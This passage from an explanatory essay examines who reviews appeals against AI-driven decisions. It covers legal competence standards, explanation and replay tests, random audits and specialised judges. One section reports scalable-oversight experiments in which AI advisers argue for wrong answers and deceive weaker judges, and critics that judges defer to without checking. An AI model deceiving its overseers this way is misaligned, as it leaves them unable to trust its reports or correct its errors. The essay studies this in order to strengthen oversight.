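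Companies in California can leave trade secrets out of their explanations without showing the secrets to anyone. Under the European approach, an outsider at least sees the secrets, but has to be able to tell whether they contain something the customer needs. The ruling sets no standard for that ability, or for what a human reviewer inside the company has to know.

### The AI Act's standard for overseers

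The EU's AI Act has the most demanding wording. Under Article 26(2), organisations that use a high-risk AI system must assign its oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority". High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. Article 14 requires the companies that build these systems to design them so that overseers can understand the systems' capacities and limitations, interpret the output correctly, stay aware of automation bias and override the result.

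However, these articles are about the people who oversee a system while it is running. The Act doesn't create an appeal, so it sets no standard for the person who hears one. An employer might use the same staff for both jobs, which would help appellants, but it could also send appeals to somebody in customer service. The word "necessary" also lets the employer decide how much competence its system requires, unless a regulator disagrees.

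Article 86 lets people affected by a decision ask for a clear explanation of the system's role in it and the decision's main elements. The explanation might help someone decide whether to appeal, but the article doesn't entitle them to a reviewer.

These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone Articles 14 and 26 until December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit. Article 86 is in a different part of the Act and seems to have kept its original date. It covers only high-risk systems, though, and the rules that define them were also postponed, so it is unclear whether anyone can rely on it yet.

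### Health insurance: a doctor who needn't know the model

American health insurance rules take the opposite approach and require domain expertise. When a Medicare Advantage patient appeals to the insurer after a denial for lack of medical necessity, federal rules require a physician to decide the appeal. The physician must have expertise in an appropriate field of medicine and must not have taken part in the original denial. Nothing requires the physician to know whether software predicted the patient's length of stay or how well it predicts.

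California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, applies to the first decision as well. Only a licensed physician or another licensed professional who is competent to evaluate the clinical issues may deny care as medically unnecessary. The Act also sets standards for the software. For example, it must not base its conclusions only on data about groups of patients, and regulators must be able to inspect it. The clinician doesn't have to know whether the software meets them. (The EU makes a similar choice for bodies that settle disputes with online platforms, which need expertise in illegal content or in platforms' rules, not in the classifiers that remove posts.)

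This choice is sensible when the patient's condition settles the question, as in Millam's case. It works less well when the model is unsound, as the hospital algorithm was, though regulators who inspect the software might notice the problem.

But a clinician's involvement does not guarantee a sound decision. Medicare's rules already require a physician or other appropriate professional to review a denial on medical grounds before the insurer issues it. Yet insurers reversed nearly all the nursing-facility denials that patients appealed in the June 2024 sample. Insurers can have other reasons to reverse a denial, but it is hard to believe that so many of these denials had received careful medical attention the first time.

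| Rule | Required knowledge of the AI system | Required knowledge of the field |
|---|---|---|
| California privacy regulations, appeals | How to interpret and use its output | None |
| UK GDPR, Article 22C | None stated | None stated |
| ICO draft guidance (recommended) | Its outputs, limitations and risks | "Suitably qualified", without naming a field |
| GDPR, with the Board's guidance | None stated beyond "capability" | None stated |
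| EU AI Act, Article 26(2), for overseers | "Necessary" competence and training | "Necessary" competence and training |
| Medicare Advantage, medical appeals to the insurer | None | Expertise in an appropriate field of medicine |
| California Physicians Make Decisions Act | None | Competence in the clinical issues |

### What would prove that a reviewer knows how to interpret an output?

Suppose a California lender refuses anyone with a credit score below 65 out of 100, and a woman with a score of 62 appeals. One reviewer knows that 62 is below the cutoff. A second also knows that about one in eight people with that score default. A third knows all of this, and also that the score is unreliable for people with less than two years of credit history and that this woman has eighteen months.

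All three reviewers could say they know how to interpret a 62, but the first can only repeat the refusal. The second can work out whether the woman's new job is strong enough evidence to change it, and the third has a reason to doubt the score itself. California's rule requires an analysis of the output, not just a comparison with a cutoff, so the second reviewer probably satisfies it and the first probably doesn't. It would be hard to argue that the rule requires the third reviewer's knowledge, which concerns the model's weaknesses rather than the meaning of its output. The ICO's draft guidance would call for that knowledge under "limitations".

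None of the rules in the table requires anyone to test what a reviewer knows about the AI system. A medical licence does show that its holder once passed examinations, but these covered medicine, not the AI system. A company would more likely offer a training certificate as evidence, but the manager in the ICO's case study could have produced one too.

A company might also point to its reviewers' decisions. Suppose two reviewers each hear 100 appeals, 10 of them against wrong refusals. One reverses eight of the wrong refusals and two of the correct ones. The other reverses ten refusals at random, on average one wrong and nine correct. Both have an overturn rate of 10%, so their records would look the same to a regulator who didn't reopen the files.

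The ICO advises organisations to monitor the results of human reviews, because frequent reversals may mean that the system has a problem. That is sensible, but a reviewer who upheld every decision would produce no reversals to notice. A written record of each review would be more useful. If the lender's reviewer had to write down what a score of 62 means and why the new job did or didn't outweigh it, an inspector could read ten such notes and judge fairly well what the reviewer understood. California's rule on appeals doesn't require them.

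It also matters who has to produce the proof. In Amsterdam, Uber had to show that its employees were competent. A Californian who makes a sworn complaint to the privacy agency must state the facts that support each alleged violation. The refused borrower has probably never met the reviewer and may have only a short letter upholding the refusal. But the agency can also investigate on its own initiative and carry out audits, so it could question the reviewer about what the score means.

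## Can explanations, tests and AI assistants make up for missing expertise?

Many reviewers can legally hear appeals against an AI system's decisions while knowing very little about the system. An organisation could try to make up for this by giving reviewers software that produces an explanation of a refusal, letting them have the system run again on an altered file, or having a second AI system criticise the first one's decision.

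### What an explanation of a refusal shows

A hypothetical lender approves anyone its model gives at least an 80% chance of repaying. The model gives one woman 77%, so the lender refuses her. The average applicant gets 84%. *Feature-importance scores* divide the seven-point difference among the facts about her. Her income of $38,000 takes off nine points, her debts take off three, and her long time in the same job adds five. A *counterfactual explanation* describes a small change that would have altered the result. In her case, the lender would have approved the loan if her income had been $3,000 higher.

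She can't tell from either explanation whether the refusal was wrong. Both describe the model, and they would be the same whether people like her repay 77% or 90% of the time.

A counterfactual may expose a false input by chance. Huang and Grote imagine a mortgage applicant who learns that the bank would have accepted her with a debt-to-income ratio below a certain figure. She works out that her ratio is already below that figure, so the bank's record must be wrong. But the bank could just as easily have sent her a counterfactual about something else. Huang and Grote think it would be simpler to let her check the record.

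Odd explanations are more tempting as evidence. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a model on data about 1,000 German borrowers, 700 of them good credit risks, and looked for strange refusals. The model refused one applicant a loan of 1,344 but would have approved a loan of 1,382. They also tried LIME, which makes many slightly altered copies of an application, runs them through the model and fits a straight-line formula to the results. LIME gave loan size a positive weight, so asking for more money improved the applicant's chances. Most people would expect the opposite, and the applicant might think this proved the refusal wrong.

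A counterfactual can expose a fault in the model without showing that the refusal was wrong. If two nearly identical applications deserve the same answer and the model treats them differently, it must be wrong about one of them, but the mistake may be the approval. One of the paper's counterexamples works roughly like this. A lender requires a 50% chance of repayment, and its model doubles the true chance for everyone below that level. An applicant with a true chance of 20% gets 40% and a refusal. A similar applicant with a true chance of 26% gets 52% and a loan. The model is faulty, but the refusal was right, and the lender should have refused the second applicant too. An odd LIME weight is even weaker evidence, because the model's estimates can be off without changing the decision for any similar application.

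The model's results for many borrowers would have given a reviewer better grounds for doubting the refusal than either explanation does. The researchers had let this model grow overcomplicated, and it was right about only 68% of the borrowers they held back for testing. Approving everybody would have been right for 70% of them. The model also refused 26.4% of the good risks, which works out at 37 of the 70 people it refused.

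An explanation can be enough when the complaint is about unlawful use of a trait such as race. In Huang and Grote's example, an employer's model rejects Kenji but would have accepted him if he had one more year of experience, or if he were white. The second fact is grounds for a complaint no matter how well the model predicts job performance. Dignum, Michael and colleagues (2025) similarly distinguish explaining a decision from justifying it in *Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions*. A lender can explain a refusal by saying it took the applicant's age into account, but to justify the refusal it would have to point to a policy, such as requiring borrowers to finish repaying before they retire.

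Changing one characteristic at a time can miss some forbidden influences. A model might still reject a Black woman if she were white or if she were a man, but accept her if she were a white man. With five characteristics that the employer must not use, there are 31 combinations to test (2⁵ − 1).

### Who chooses the explanation

Kenji's employer could truthfully tell him about only the year of experience. Huang and Grote call this kind of selective explanation "explanation hacking", a term they take from other philosophers. They point out that an organisation facing a complaint has an obvious reason to give one.

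The organisation can also choose the explanation method. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a comparison of six feature-importance methods in which the median correlation between their rankings was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Much of this disagreement comes from the methods measuring different things. If the refused woman's debts were exactly average, a method that compares her with the average applicant would give them a score of zero, while a method that measures the effect of small changes might rank them first. A lender that did not want to discuss her debts could choose the first method without saying anything false.

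The explanation for a decision can also depend on which model made it. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) used 20 datasets to compare pairs of models that made the same prediction about the same person. In 76.8% of pairs, at least one of the three most important features differed. Some of these differences are minor, because the third and fourth features may be almost tied, but 8% of pairs had none of their top three in common. In census data, one model's top three sometimes included sex when the other's did not, so someone checking for discrimination could reach a different conclusion depending on which model the organisation had used.

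Language models can write out reasons for a decision, which are much easier to read than a list of weights. In *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025) cite Brazil's INACIA system, which sorts legal cases into "grounded in law", "not grounded in law" and "inconclusive" and explains each result. They ask whether explanations have to be *faithful*, reflecting how the system actually reached its answer, or only plausible. A language model produces text in order, so reasons it writes after its answer can't have produced that answer. Reasons it writes first can influence the answer, but may omit other influences. If changing an applicant's postcode turns a refusal into an approval, and the written reasons don't mention the postcode, they were incomplete.

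Metikoš and van Domselaar note that the legal scholars Babic and Cohen call explanations of opaque models "fool's gold". Babic and Cohen are also among those who proposed bringing in humans only on appeal, so they presumably don't expect such explanations to replace the reviewer's own assessment. Another option is to use only models simple enough to read directly. Metikoš and van Domselaar report that these can be as accurate as opaque ones for some purposes, such as predicting reoffending, though they may cost more to develop, and requiring them might rule out language models. Even a faithful explanation would describe only the model. The people who priced flats could see the model's full formula, which is a perfectly faithful explanation, and they still followed the model when it was badly wrong.

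### Four tests that need no programming

A reviewer can also find out how the system behaves by running it again. Suppose a city uses a language model to decide who gets emergency rent grants. The model refuses a man because he appears able to pay the rent from his $6,000 in savings. He appeals, with a bank letter showing that $5,400 of this belongs to his sister.

The reviewer first asks the city's staff to *replay* the decision, using the saved file and the same version of the model. A conventional scoring model should give the same score. If it doesn't, the record is incomplete or somebody has changed the system, and the reviewer can't rely on either. A language model's answer may vary, so the reviewer has the staff *repeat* the run 20 times. The model refuses the man 16 times. The true refusal rate could plausibly be from 56% to 94%, so the original refusal was probably not a fluke, but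 an identical applicant could easily have received the money.

Next, the reviewer has them *change one fact*, replacing $6,000 with $600, and run the file another 20 times. The model refuses only three times, so the savings mattered. A single run of the corrected file would not have shown this, because the model had approved the uncorrected file in four of 20 runs.

Finally, the reviewer *compares similar cases*. The city finds that it approved 27 of 30 past applicants who had similar rent, income and household size, and savings below $1,000. This supports the appeal, but perhaps only weakly if the same model decided all 30 cases. Cases that a caseworker had investigated would be better evidence. The reviewer should also set the criteria for similarity before seeing the results, or the city could choose its comparisons selectively, as Kenji's employer did with its explanation.

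The reviewer now knows that the refusal depended on the savings figure, and still has to decide whether the bank letter is genuine.

| Test | Records it needs | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | The model's exact version and settings, its instructions, and every document it received | Whether the record matches the decision |
| Repeat | The same | Whether the result was partly luck |
| Change one fact | The same, with evidence of the correct fact | Whether that fact affected the result |
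| Compare similar cases | Past files that staff can search, with the decisions and preferably what happened later | Whether the organisation treated similar people alike |

Organisations often don't keep such records for long enough, or in enough detail. If a city deletes its logs after 30 days, for example, it can't replay a decision that someone appeals after 60 days. In *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable*, Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues (2025) propose a score for how open a system is to challenge, based partly on how detailed its records are and how long the organisation keeps them.

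Such tests could have saved much work in some of the earlier disputes. In Arkansas, anyone able to switch the diabetes entry on and off in a few files would have seen that it never changed the result. State officials would have had to say whether they intended that. In the hearings where 60 of a nurse's 286 answers counted, a reviewer could have changed each answer in turn and seen which ones changed the result. This would miss answers that matter only in combination.

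The tests have limits. Rerunning the hospital algorithm would have produced the same score, and changing a patient's race would not have affected it, because race was not an input. The software that rated Houston's teachers couldn't recalculate one teacher's score without analysing the whole district again. An altered file can also be unrealistic. If a reviewer changes an applicant's age from 25 to 60 but leaves three years of work history, the result may change because of the unusual combination rather than the age.

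Huang and Grote would let appellants run their own tests, so that the organisation doesn't decide which questions to ask. They would limit the number of tests, because someone with unlimited access could reconstruct the model or learn private information from it. Appellants may waste the few tests they get, since people often don't know which facts about themselves matter. Huang and Grote compare them to a patient with a headache who can't think of any relevant change in their life until a doctor asks the right question. They suggest providing caseworkers who know the model and the field. This still requires expertise, but one caseworker could help many appellants.

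### An adviser, a critic or two opponents

An AI assistant might suggest which fact to change. The relevant research field, *scalable oversight*, looks for ways to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports an early experiment in which people who could chat with an unreliable language model did much better than the model alone or people without it.

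Researchers call it *consultancy* when a single adviser argues for an answer and a less informed judge decides whether to believe it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that anyone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the judge's position. A reviewer who asks an insurer's software to defend a denial would be too. In *debate*, two advisers argue for opposite answers. The idea is that lying is harder than refuting a lie, so the adviser with the true answer should usually win.

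Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, compared debate with consultancy using human advisers, many of them from New York University's debating team. The judges had to answer difficult questions about science fiction stories they had not read. The advisers had read the stories and could reveal short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. The debates were also shorter and revealed only 3.5% of the story on average.

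The consultants argued for the wrong answer half the time, and fooled the judges in 40% of those cases. The judges therefore rejected about 60% of wrong advice, and their overall accuracy of 74% implies that they also rejected about 12% of right advice, a gap of 48 percentage points. The equivalent gap for debate is 68 points (84% minus 16%). Both gaps are far larger than the 11 points in the earlier experiment on AI advice, though the tasks are too different for a close comparison.

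About half of the mistakes in consultancies occurred because the judge never got the key evidence out of a dishonest adviser. In the debates that judges got wrong, the honest adviser had often failed to use the best evidence, and a third of the mistakes involved a judge who stopped too soon. When GPT-4 replaced the human advisers, debate lost its advantage: judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 was bad at finding useful quotations and at lying.

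Later studies used better AI debaters. Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, also hid the text from the judge. They found that debates between stronger language models helped weaker judges, and more persuasive debaters helped them more. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended the comparison to mathematics, programming, logic and questions about images, with language models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant argued for a randomly assigned answer. But when judges could see the same information as the debaters, they did not consistently do better with debate than when answering alone. So part of the benefit in the other experiments probably came from showing judges evidence they could not otherwise see.

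### Recent results with people and with AI critics

Most reviewers have an opinion before they hear an argument. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) studied 507 people, about half of whom started with a false belief about an unfamiliar scientific topic. The share who chose the right statement rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among those who read a debate between two AI systems and answered a question on the same point, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% among those who heard from a single AI adviser.

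The improvement is encouraging, but 57.6% is not much better than tossing a coin. The two groups finished only nine points apart, and with fewer than a hundred people in each, that difference could be due to chance. Combining several judges' votes worked better than relying on one judge. Majority votes after the debate were right 62.5% of the time, or 65.3% when more confident people's votes counted for more. Letting people discuss the question after the debate barely improved accuracy.

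Debate may be better at protecting a correct opinion than producing one. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested people's judgments of claims about COVID-19. Among those with mainstream views, right answers became wrong in 22.9% of sessions with a single adviser and 8.6% of sessions with debate. A reviewer who correctly suspects a mistake is in a similar position to the people with a single adviser when the organisation's own software is the only adviser.

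A full debate may be unnecessary. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one AI model answer programming and logic problems, a second agree or object, and a weaker model judge the answer. In three of five combinations of models, the critic clearly made the judge better at telling right answers from wrong ones, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. A single critique gave nearly all of the benefit.

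In the other two combinations, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising a wrong answer, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion without checking it. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, and people may behave differently from AI judges. Still, this suggests that a reviewer should check an AI critic's objections against the file. A reviewer can do that in a minute if the critic writes "the insurer's letter says she can walk, but the physiotherapist's note of August 20 says she can't", but "this denial appears unreasonable" gives the reviewer no specific fact to look up.

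Very weak judges may do better if the advisers cooperate instead of debating. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI advisers worked through their disagreement step by step. This beat debate by 6.3% on average with the weakest AI judges, but did slightly worse with stronger ones. In an appeal, however, the two advisers could agree on something false, and the reviewer would then hear no objection.

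### How closely these experiments resemble appeals

Questions about a hidden story are a fair model of some appeals, because a patient's file may run to hundreds of pages, with the decisive fact in a few lines that a busy reviewer never reads. An AI system arguing for Dolores Millam could have quoted whatever her records said about the hoist, and software could have confirmed that the quotation was genuine.

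Other appeals are less like this. A decisive fact may be missing from the file, as Meehl's broken leg would be, so neither side can quote it. A dispute about whether somebody will repay a loan may have no right answer. Michael and colleagues also warn that debate may not work for knowledge that comes from very many examples, because no short quotation can convey it. Knowledge of the bias in the hospital algorithm was of this kind.

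In the experiments, the two answers were also equally likely to be right. If only 10 of every 100 appeals were against wrong refusals, a reviewer as accurate as Michael and colleagues' debate judges would correct about eight of those refusals and wrongly reverse about 14 correct ones. A reviewer can allow for this by demanding stronger evidence when most appeals are weak, but needs to know how often appeals are weak.

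### Help for appellants and gatekeepers

An AI assistant could ask appellants the questions that Huang and Grote want a caseworker to ask, and then draft the appeal. In the badly argued Canadian refugee cases, an assistant with access to the tribunal's file could have looked for mistakes that the lawyer did not point out. AI assistants would also write fluent appeals for people with weak cases, so gatekeepers could no longer tell much from the quality of the writing. That might be an improvement, since good cases have failed because of bad writing.

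For gatekeepers, the main benefit of an AI assistant is that it can read the whole file when they have time only for a summary. But a gatekeeper who reads a label such as "not grounded in law" and the reasons for it is relying on a single system. It would be safer to have a second system argue for admitting each case that the first would reject. The gatekeeper could then check one or two specific claims, which takes much less time than reading the whole file.

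### When the assistant makes the same mistakes

An AI assistant may share the faults of the system it checks, particularly if both use the same model or learned from similar data. Suppose a benefits system has wrongly refused 100 people, and the assistant normally spots 70% of such mistakes. If it misreads 60 of the files the same way the benefits system did, it will catch only about 28 of the mistakes (70% of the other 40). A reviewer who sees no objection in the remaining 72 cases may feel more confident in those refusals than they would without the assistant.

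Carro and colleagues found some evidence that using a mix of AI models helps. When seven different AI judges discussed a question after a debate, their accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. When the seven were copies of one model, accuracy fell slightly, from 50.9% to 48.1%. In those groups, judges in the minority were more likely to abandon a right answer than a wrong one. A critic from the same supplier as the decision system might defer to it in a similar way, although the models in this study were reaching verdicts rather than criticising someone else's.

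Debate between AI models doesn't expose errors that both sides share. Michael and colleagues suggest using the same model on both sides, so that neither has the better advocate. That would be fairer than most court cases, but if the model has learned to treat health costs as a measure of health needs, neither side will challenge that assumption.

An organisation can measure how serious the problem is before it relies on an assistant. It could collect refusals by the same system that courts or reviewers later found wrong, mix them with sound ones, and count how many of each the assistant objects to. After the lawsuit, Arkansas could have built such a collection from the files of people with cerebral palsy. The results would cover only the kinds of mistake already known, so the organisation would still need people to look for new ones.

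## How can an appeals system put expertise where it is needed?

Explanations and AI assistants help whoever is reviewing an appeal. An organisation can also decide who the reviewer is, which cases the reviewer sees together, and which side loses when nobody can settle a question. A technically trained judge supplies knowledge of the system that an ordinary reviewer lacks, and a free adviser does the same for an appellant, but neither helps someone who never suspected that they were wrongly refused.

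### Specialised judges

Most of the evidence on specialised judges comes from American patent law. Since 1982, a single court, the Federal Circuit, has heard patent appeals. It is hard to say whether this court makes fewer mistakes than generalists would, because the only generalist court that decides the same appeals is the Supreme Court, which takes few of them. But the Federal Circuit reviews different kinds of decision-maker on the same question, whether a patent is valid. Some are administrative judges with scientific training who work for the patent office, and others are ordinary federal trial judges or juries.

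*Experts, Generalists, Laypeople -- and the Federal Circuit* (Sipe, 2018) used more than two thousand of the court's orders and opinions to compare how often it upheld findings by scientifically trained judges, trial judges and juries. The results give mixed support for expertise. The court upheld the scientifically trained judges' findings more often than the trial judges', especially on questions of fact, but it upheld juries' findings most often of all. A trial judge's previous experience with patent cases seemed to make no difference.

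The Federal Circuit overturns a factual finding by a jury or the patent office only if it lacks "substantial evidence", but it can overturn a trial judge's finding for "clear error", which is a somewhat easier test to meet. Jurors are unlikely to understand patents better than judges do, so this difference in deference is a better explanation for why the court upholds juries more often. How often a court upholds decisions therefore depends partly on how much it defers to whoever made them.

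Other studies compare trial judges who have heard many patent cases with those who have heard few. Kesan and Ball (2011), in *Judicial Experience and the Efficiency and Accuracy of Patent Adjudication*, found a "real but moderate case" for a specialised trial court. Lemley, Li and Urban, in *Does Familiarity Breed Contempt Among Judges Deciding Patent Cases?*, note that experienced judges' reversal rates are not reliably different from other judges', but found that patent owners do better on infringement before inexperienced judges. So experience seems to change the decisions, but without knowing the right answers we can't say that it improves them. Similarly, if an insurer's veteran reviewers reversed fewer denials than its new ones, the insurer couldn't tell from that alone which group was more accurate.

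Specialisation also has drawbacks. Lemley and colleagues mention the worry that specialised patent courts may be open to bias and even capture, because their importance depends on that of patents and their judges spend time with patent lawyers. A panel that heard only appeals against one hospital algorithm would have a similar problem. It would have no work if the hospital dropped the algorithm, and the developers would be the people best able to teach it how the algorithm works.

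Kesan and Ball describe a proposal by the legal scholar Arti Rai to limit this danger. Specialists would try patent cases, since the facts matter most at trial, but judges with a broader outlook would hear the appeals, because those rulings shape the law. For AI decisions, that might mean having specialists establish how a model behaves and generalists decide whether using it is fair.

Specialists also take time to train. In 2020 the Board of Veterans' Appeals, which hears American veterans' appeals over disability and other benefits, stopped requiring new judges to have seven years' experience of veterans' law. According to written testimony in *Examining the VA Appeals Process* (House Committee on Veterans' Affairs, 2024), recruits without that experience issued one to six decisions a week, while experienced judges issued 13 to 26. The figures come from a law firm and a staff union that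 opposed the change, and they don't measure the accuracy of the decisions.

### Technical judges beside legal ones

The Unified Patent Court, which opened in June 2023 and serves most EU countries, puts legal and technical judges on the same panel. Its central division normally has two legal judges and one technical judge, and its appeal panels normally have three legal and two technical. Local divisions have three legal judges, but either side can ask for a technical judge to join them. A technical judge needs a degree and proven expertise in a field of technology, and some knowledge of patent litigation. The court picks one from a pool to match the field of the case, so a chemist can sit in a case about a drug.

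The technical judge can question the parties' experts directly, explain a point to the other judges while they deliberate, and vote. But nobody can cross-examine a judge. If the technical judge misunderstands something and repeats it to the others in private, the parties may not find out until they read the ruling. Many of the technical judges are also part-time and work as patent attorneys, so the court has to watch for conflicts of interest.

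It is too early to say whether the mixed panels decide more cases correctly. Comparing local panels with and without a technical judge wouldn't answer this question, because the parties probably ask for a technical judge when the technology is difficult.

A similar pool of experts could serve several appeals bodies. A statistician who understands credit scoring might sit on a panel for a lender, then on one for a housing agency. But even a judge with technical knowledge would have needed Fujitsu's error log to decide Lee Castleton's case.

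### Who asks the expert the question?

A court can also bring in an expert for a single case. American federal judges may appoint their own expert, who reports to both sides and whom both sides may question. English courts can instead appoint an *assessor*, who advises the judge during the case but doesn't give evidence or face cross-examination. Shipping courts have long used experienced mariners as assessors to advise on how a competent crew would have avoided a collision.

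An expert's answer depends heavily on what the judge asks. An expert might well say that the hospital algorithm predicted costs accurately, but would say no if asked whether a Black patient and a white patient with the same score were equally ill.

When each side hires its own expert, each can ask the questions that help its case. This works only if both can pay, as they could in the *Bates* litigation over Horizon. English courts can order the two sides to share one expert, and each side can then send that expert its own instructions. That seems a good model for appeals against AI decisions, because it lets the appellant's representative ask questions that the organisation would prefer to leave out.

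An assessor can suggest better questions as the case goes on. But if the judge and the assessor talk privately, the parties can't correct the assessor's mistakes. English judges in shipping cases are therefore expected to tell the parties what they asked the assessor and what advice they got, so the parties' lawyers can respond before the ruling. An appeals body that uses a technical adviser could easily do the same.

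Either arrangement is too expensive for a dispute over a few hundred dollars, unless one expert's report can be used in many appeals against the same model's decisions.

### Grouping appeals against the same system

Reading appeals together also helps reviewers notice a fault they couldn't see in any single file. The number of appeals needed depends on the size of the group and of the problem.

Suppose 10% of a system's refusals are wrong in general, but 20% are wrong for people with kidney disease, who make up 5% of those refused. If wrongly refused people with kidney disease appeal and win as often as other wrongly refused people, they will account for about 9.5% of the successful appeals instead of 5%:

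(0.05 × 0.20) ÷ (0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.10) ≈ 0.095

Reviewers need about 225 successful appeals to have an 80% chance of finding this difference statistically significant by the usual test. A hospital with 20 successful appeals a year would take about 11 years to reach that number, while a central body that heard the appeals from 20 such hospitals would take about seven months.

That assumes somebody thought to count the people with kidney disease. If the reviewers checked 20 unrelated groups this way, one would probably look suspicious by chance, so they should confirm any pattern with new cases before acting on it.

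Cohen and colleagues suggest such a central body, possibly a regulated outside organisation like an accounting auditor, to hear appeals from every hospital that uses the same system. But they point out that each hospital may have adjusted the system to its own patients, the law may not let hospitals share patient records, and outside review might expose hospitals to more lawsuits. As a compromise, hospitals could hear their own appeals using a common template and pass on information about the results. That information would probably be enough to count diagnoses, which doesn't require names or full medical records.

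Grouping appeals can hurt an appellant whose own case is urgent. A patient who can't stand up shouldn't have to wait while a panel collects 225 appeals. Reviewers could rule on her case immediately and report the suspected fault to whoever is looking for patterns. US lawmakers have also considered grouping veterans' appeals, and the Congressional Research Service (2024) discussed the proposed legislation together with official guidelines on combining claims.

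Finding the pattern is useful only if somebody then changes the system. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* calls for remedies that "fix both outcomes and rules". Landau and colleagues want agencies to track the number and nature of challenges, and to be able to withdraw a system if the challenges show it is flawed.

### Finding mistakes that nobody has appealed

Grouping still depends on people appealing. An organisation can avoid this by reviewing a random sample of its decisions. *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* (Ho, Marcus and Ray, 2021), a draft report for an American body that advises government agencies, gives several reasons for doing so. People who can't afford help may not appeal even when they have a good case. Usually only those who are refused can appeal, so appeals rarely reveal wrong approvals. And winning an appeal may not change how the agency decides the next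 case. By the early 2000s, the Social Security Administration had learned that much the same reasons kept coming up when reviewers sent back its judges' decisions.

A random sample also gives an error rate, which appeals can't. To check whether the refusals of people with kidney disease are wrong 20% of the time instead of the usual 10%, auditors need about 86 of those people's files for an 80% chance of a significant result:

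n = [(1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9) + 0.84 × √(0.2 × 0.8)) ÷ (0.2 − 0.1)]² ≈ 86

If only one refused applicant in 20 has kidney disease, a simple random sample would need about 1,720 files to include 86 of theirs. At two hours a file, that would take 3,440 hours. Auditors who selected at random from the kidney patients alone would need 172 hours. Ho, Marcus and Ray recommend this method, called *stratified sampling*, for investigating suspected problems. Rarer mistakes require far more files. If the two error rates were 1% and 2%, the auditors would need about 980 files from kidney patients.

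These calculations assume that the auditors can tell which refusals were wrong. Ho, Marcus and Ray say that auditors should have substantial experience of the kind of decisions they check, the respect of the decision-makers, and enough independence to criticise them. Auditors hired from inside the department have the experience but are less independent, while outsiders are more independent but less experienced. Auditing an AI system presents the same difficulty, and the experienced insiders may also have built the system.

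An organisation can also refer certain cases for review automatically, as Medicare does when an insurer upholds its own denial. It could refer refusals that scored just below the threshold, or those on which equally accurate models disagree. Such rules find doubtful cases more efficiently than random selection, but only when somebody has anticipated the reason for doubt. Neither rule would have referred the fairly ill patients to whom the hospital algorithm gave middling scores.

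### Why audits of veterans' appeals achieved so little

For nearly 15 years, the Board of Veterans' Appeals had a team of full-time lawyers audit a random 5–10% of its judges' draft decisions. If the lawyers found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct the draft before it went out. Veterans who were still dissatisfied could appeal to a separate court.

Because drafts were selected for checking at random, *Quality review of mass adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) could compare the drafts that the team had checked with the ones it hadn't, using records of nearly 600,000 cases. Checking had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed to the court or how often they won there.

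The researchers think this was "likely by design". The Board also used the audits to calculate an accuracy rate, which it reported to Congress as between 91% and 95%, so the Board looked worse whenever the team found more errors. *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, from Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR), reports that the team counted errors very leniently. When veterans appealed decisions the team had passed as free of error, the court sent the cases back nearly three-quarters of the time. At an accuracy rate of 93%, the lawyers would have objected to only about seven of every hundred drafts they read, and the other 93 would have gone out unchanged. David Ames, who had run the audits and co-authored the study, said the audits had wasted some of the Board's best lawyers on "an essentially arbitrary number".

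The high rate of returned cases doesn't prove that the Board wrongly refused all these veterans. At the 2023 hearing, its vice chairman, Kenneth Arnold, told the House committee that in most returned cases the two sides' lawyers agree to send the case back, much as in a settlement, usually so that the Board can explain its decision better. He said few of these veterans end up with more money. When the court's judges do rule on the merits, he said, they uphold about 500 decisions a year and reverse only one or two dozen.

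Zachary Stolz, whose law firm represents veterans, replied that this leaves out the cases that judges themselves sent back. In 2022 the judges upheld 411 decisions, or 27%, and at least partly set aside about 1,120. He added that the agreed returns often involve real mistakes, such as ignoring evidence in the veteran's favour. Both men had a stake in the answer, because the Board wants to look accurate and firms like Stolz's earn fees when cases go back. Neither gave the number of veterans who should have received more. But even if many of the mistakes were only poor explanations, the audits were supposed to catch those too.

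GAO, Congress's auditor, reviewed the programme again in *VA Disability Benefits* (2023). The programme's team could report only errors that the Board called "undebatable", and only if most of the team's lawyers and their chief agreed. The judge could then ignore the report. GAO could not verify the accuracy rates for two of the four years it examined, because the Board had lost data. In 2024, the Board told GAO that judges now had to say in writing whether they accepted the criticism. The Board rejected GAO's recommendation to study how consistent its judges were, arguing that it would be wrong to force independent judges to agree.

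This evidence doesn't rule out random audits. The Board tested one kind, in which lawyers reread human decisions under a very forgiving standard and the organisation published the results as a measure of its own performance. An insurer auditing its refusal software would also be tempted to be forgiving. *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* (Ames et al., 2020) concludes that neither courts nor internal management can fix the problem alone, and recommends combining them with oversight by the people affected.

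Ho, Marcus and Ray suggest checking the auditors by comparing how often reviewers later overturn decisions that passed an audit with how often they overturn unaudited ones. If the rates are the same, the auditors' standard may be too low.

### Making the organisation justify its decision

A reviewer who can't tell whether a refusal was wrong has to uphold it if the appellant has the burden of proof and overturn it if the organisation does, as happened when Eindhoven couldn't explain its fraud analysis.

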